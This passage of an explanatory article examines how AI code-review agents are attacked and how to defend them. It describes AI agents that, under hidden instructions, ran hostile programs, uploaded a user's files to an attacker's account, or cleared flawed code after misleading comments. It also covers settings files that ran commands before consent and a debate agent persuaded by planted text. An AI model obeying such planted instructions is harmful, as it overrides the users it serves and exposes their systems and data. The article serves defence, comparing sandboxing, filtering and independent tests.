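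The researchers had designed the files for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they also fooled GPT-5.5 and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The two newer models sometimes noticed that something about the program didn't fit but ran it anyway. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found no prompt injections in the library when asked directly whether it contained any.

The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack needs an optional mode in which the tool approves most commands itself, and that it matters only when the agent reviews code from someone the user can't trust. Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind. AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate.

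Anthropic's own figures look much better. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. The two results are compatible, because a benchmark averages over many attacks, most of which fail, whereas AI Now carefully built one attack and reused it, as a real attacker would.

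AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it fell outside their vulnerability reporting programmes. ITPro asked both companies for comment for its article *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* but had no response by publication. Claude Code warns users when it starts that it can make mistakes and that prompt injection is a risk. Checkmarx credits Anthropic for the warning but doubts that many people take it seriously.

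AI Now advises organisations with safety-critical systems not to let an agent read untrusted material if the agent can run code or reach anything sensitive. Mahammadli accepts the finding but disagrees that it undermines AI for defence. He blames a set-up in which one process reads untrusted code, runs commands and has access to valuable systems, with only a classifier to stop it. His position seems more useful for code review, where reading untrusted code is often the whole purpose, but running commands and having access to valuable systems are optional.

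### What each defence stops

Read-only access would have stopped AI Now's attack, because the reviewing model couldn't have run the hostile program. But a model with read-only access can still be misled about whether code is vulnerable, as Wu and Nita-Rotaru showed with detectors that didn't run the code. The model also can't confirm a flaw by testing it.

Isolation lets the model run tests and limits the damage if one of them is malicious. It involves running tests in containers or virtual machines, as review harnesses do, and keeping passwords and keys out of the test environment so that a program can't steal them. AI Now objects that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two CVEs in Claude Code's sandbox. That is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, but a sandbox still makes an attack harder, because the attacker also has to find a flaw in it.

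A sandboxed agent can leak data through its connection to the model's provider. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of those was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic now checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. A review harness that can connect only to the model's provider would need the same check.

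Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared several ways to protect the verdict. The simplest was an instruction to treat all comments as untrusted. Another was to review the code separately with the comments removed, then give the detector the result along with the full code. The table shows the share of flaws that the attacker hid.

| Detector | No defence | Instruction to distrust comments | Separate review without comments |
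|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

The instruction made little difference to three of the four. The detectors often acknowledged that the comment was untrusted and then repeated its claim as fact. The separate review worked perfectly for VulnLLM-R and hardly at all for VulTrial, where later steps could overturn its result.

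VulTrial, in which several agents debate each finding and one defends the code, shows how a second reviewer can fail. When the agent looking for flaws questioned a misleading comment, the defending agent cited the comment and persuaded the others. A second reviewer helps only if it hasn't read the same misleading text, or if the first reviewer's finding stands until someone produces better evidence. Anthropic warns of a related problem with subagents, which each handle one part of a larger job. The main agent may give more weight to a subagent's summary than to the raw file, even though the file may have misled the subagent.

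The best results came from a filter, a separate model that removed every comment whose claim it couldn't verify from the visible code before the detector saw the code. Fewer than 3% of the attacker's strongest comments got past the filter and still hid the flaw. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the attacker wrote those comments to fool the detectors and couldn't adapt them to the filter. The filter also removes true comments it can't verify, such as a note that another component has already checked the customer's identity.

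Human approval is the last of the usual defences, and people are not very good at it. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Isolation also helps here by reducing the number of requests, which fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely. A person who decides once a day whether to let an agent contact the outside world will probably think harder about it than one who approves every command.

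### When the code can change its reviewer

The code under review can sometimes even change the reviewing tool. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders told Anthropic about three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and the project contained a settings file for Claude Code. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran a command in it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

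One of Phoenix's disputed findings raises the same problem for automatic reviews, which have no user to ask. If the tool takes its settings from the proposed change, whoever proposes the change can influence how the review runs. Anthropic replied that whoever sets up the automation is responsible for deciding what to trust. That may be fair, but a shop owner who copies a standard configuration may not know they had a decision to make.

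In such a case, the argument for trusting the review is circular. The owner believes the code is safe because the tool reported it as safe, but the tool is reliable only if the code hasn't interfered with it.

As an invented example, suppose outsiders send the web shop 100 new pages, 10 of them flawed. A reviewer misses 3 of the flawed pages and raises false alarms on 9 of the 90 sound ones. It passes 84 pages, 3 of them flawed, so a page with a clean report has a 3.6% chance of being flawed, down from 10% before the review. Now suppose the flawed pages can influence the reviewer, and it misses 9 of them while raising the same 9 false alarms. It passes 90 pages, 9 of them flawed, so the chance of a flaw in a page with a clean report is still 10%.

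This is the worst case, because it assumes that nearly every flawed page comes from someone trying to hide the flaw. Most flaws are honest mistakes and come with no text addressed to the model, so the owner can trust a clean report more when the code comes from a colleague than when it comes from a stranger.

A report that a flaw exists doesn't have this weakness. Phoenix ran its proofs of concept against the released version of Claude Code and recorded the resulting commands. Anyone can repeat the test and see the same result, so it doesn't matter that a Claude model helped with the search, or whether that model was biased.

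To trust a clean report, the owner needs evidence that the code's author couldn't influence. The easiest step is to start the reviewer from a known copy, with settings stored outside the project. Phoenix recommends this for automatic reviews, and advises against running Claude Code unsupervised on changes from outside contributors. A harness should be reviewed using a different one, because a fault in how it reads files could hide the lines that contain the fault.

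Tools that don't read comments also help. Wu and Nita-Rotaru note that a conventional static analyser can still catch the flaws that their comments hid from the AI detectors. It would help less with the invoice page, because such tools are poor at finding missing permission checks.

Flawed code can pass a project's own tests, so a reviewer needs to run tests of its own. Wu and Nita-Rotaru used only flawed code that compiled and passed the project's tests, where there were any. *CyberDual* (2026), which sets one agent to hide a bug and another to catch and repair it, also treats passing tests as weak evidence and recommends that the reviewer try the changed code with its own inputs. Those inputs have to be able to trigger the flaw. In one of Checkmarx's tests, Claude Code correctly suspected a vulnerability but tried only a simpler attack, which didn't work, and dismissed the suspicion as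 a false alarm.

For the invoice page, the right test is a request from one customer for another customer's invoice. If the owner keeps that test where contributors can't edit it and runs it on every proposed change, no comment in the code can affect the result.
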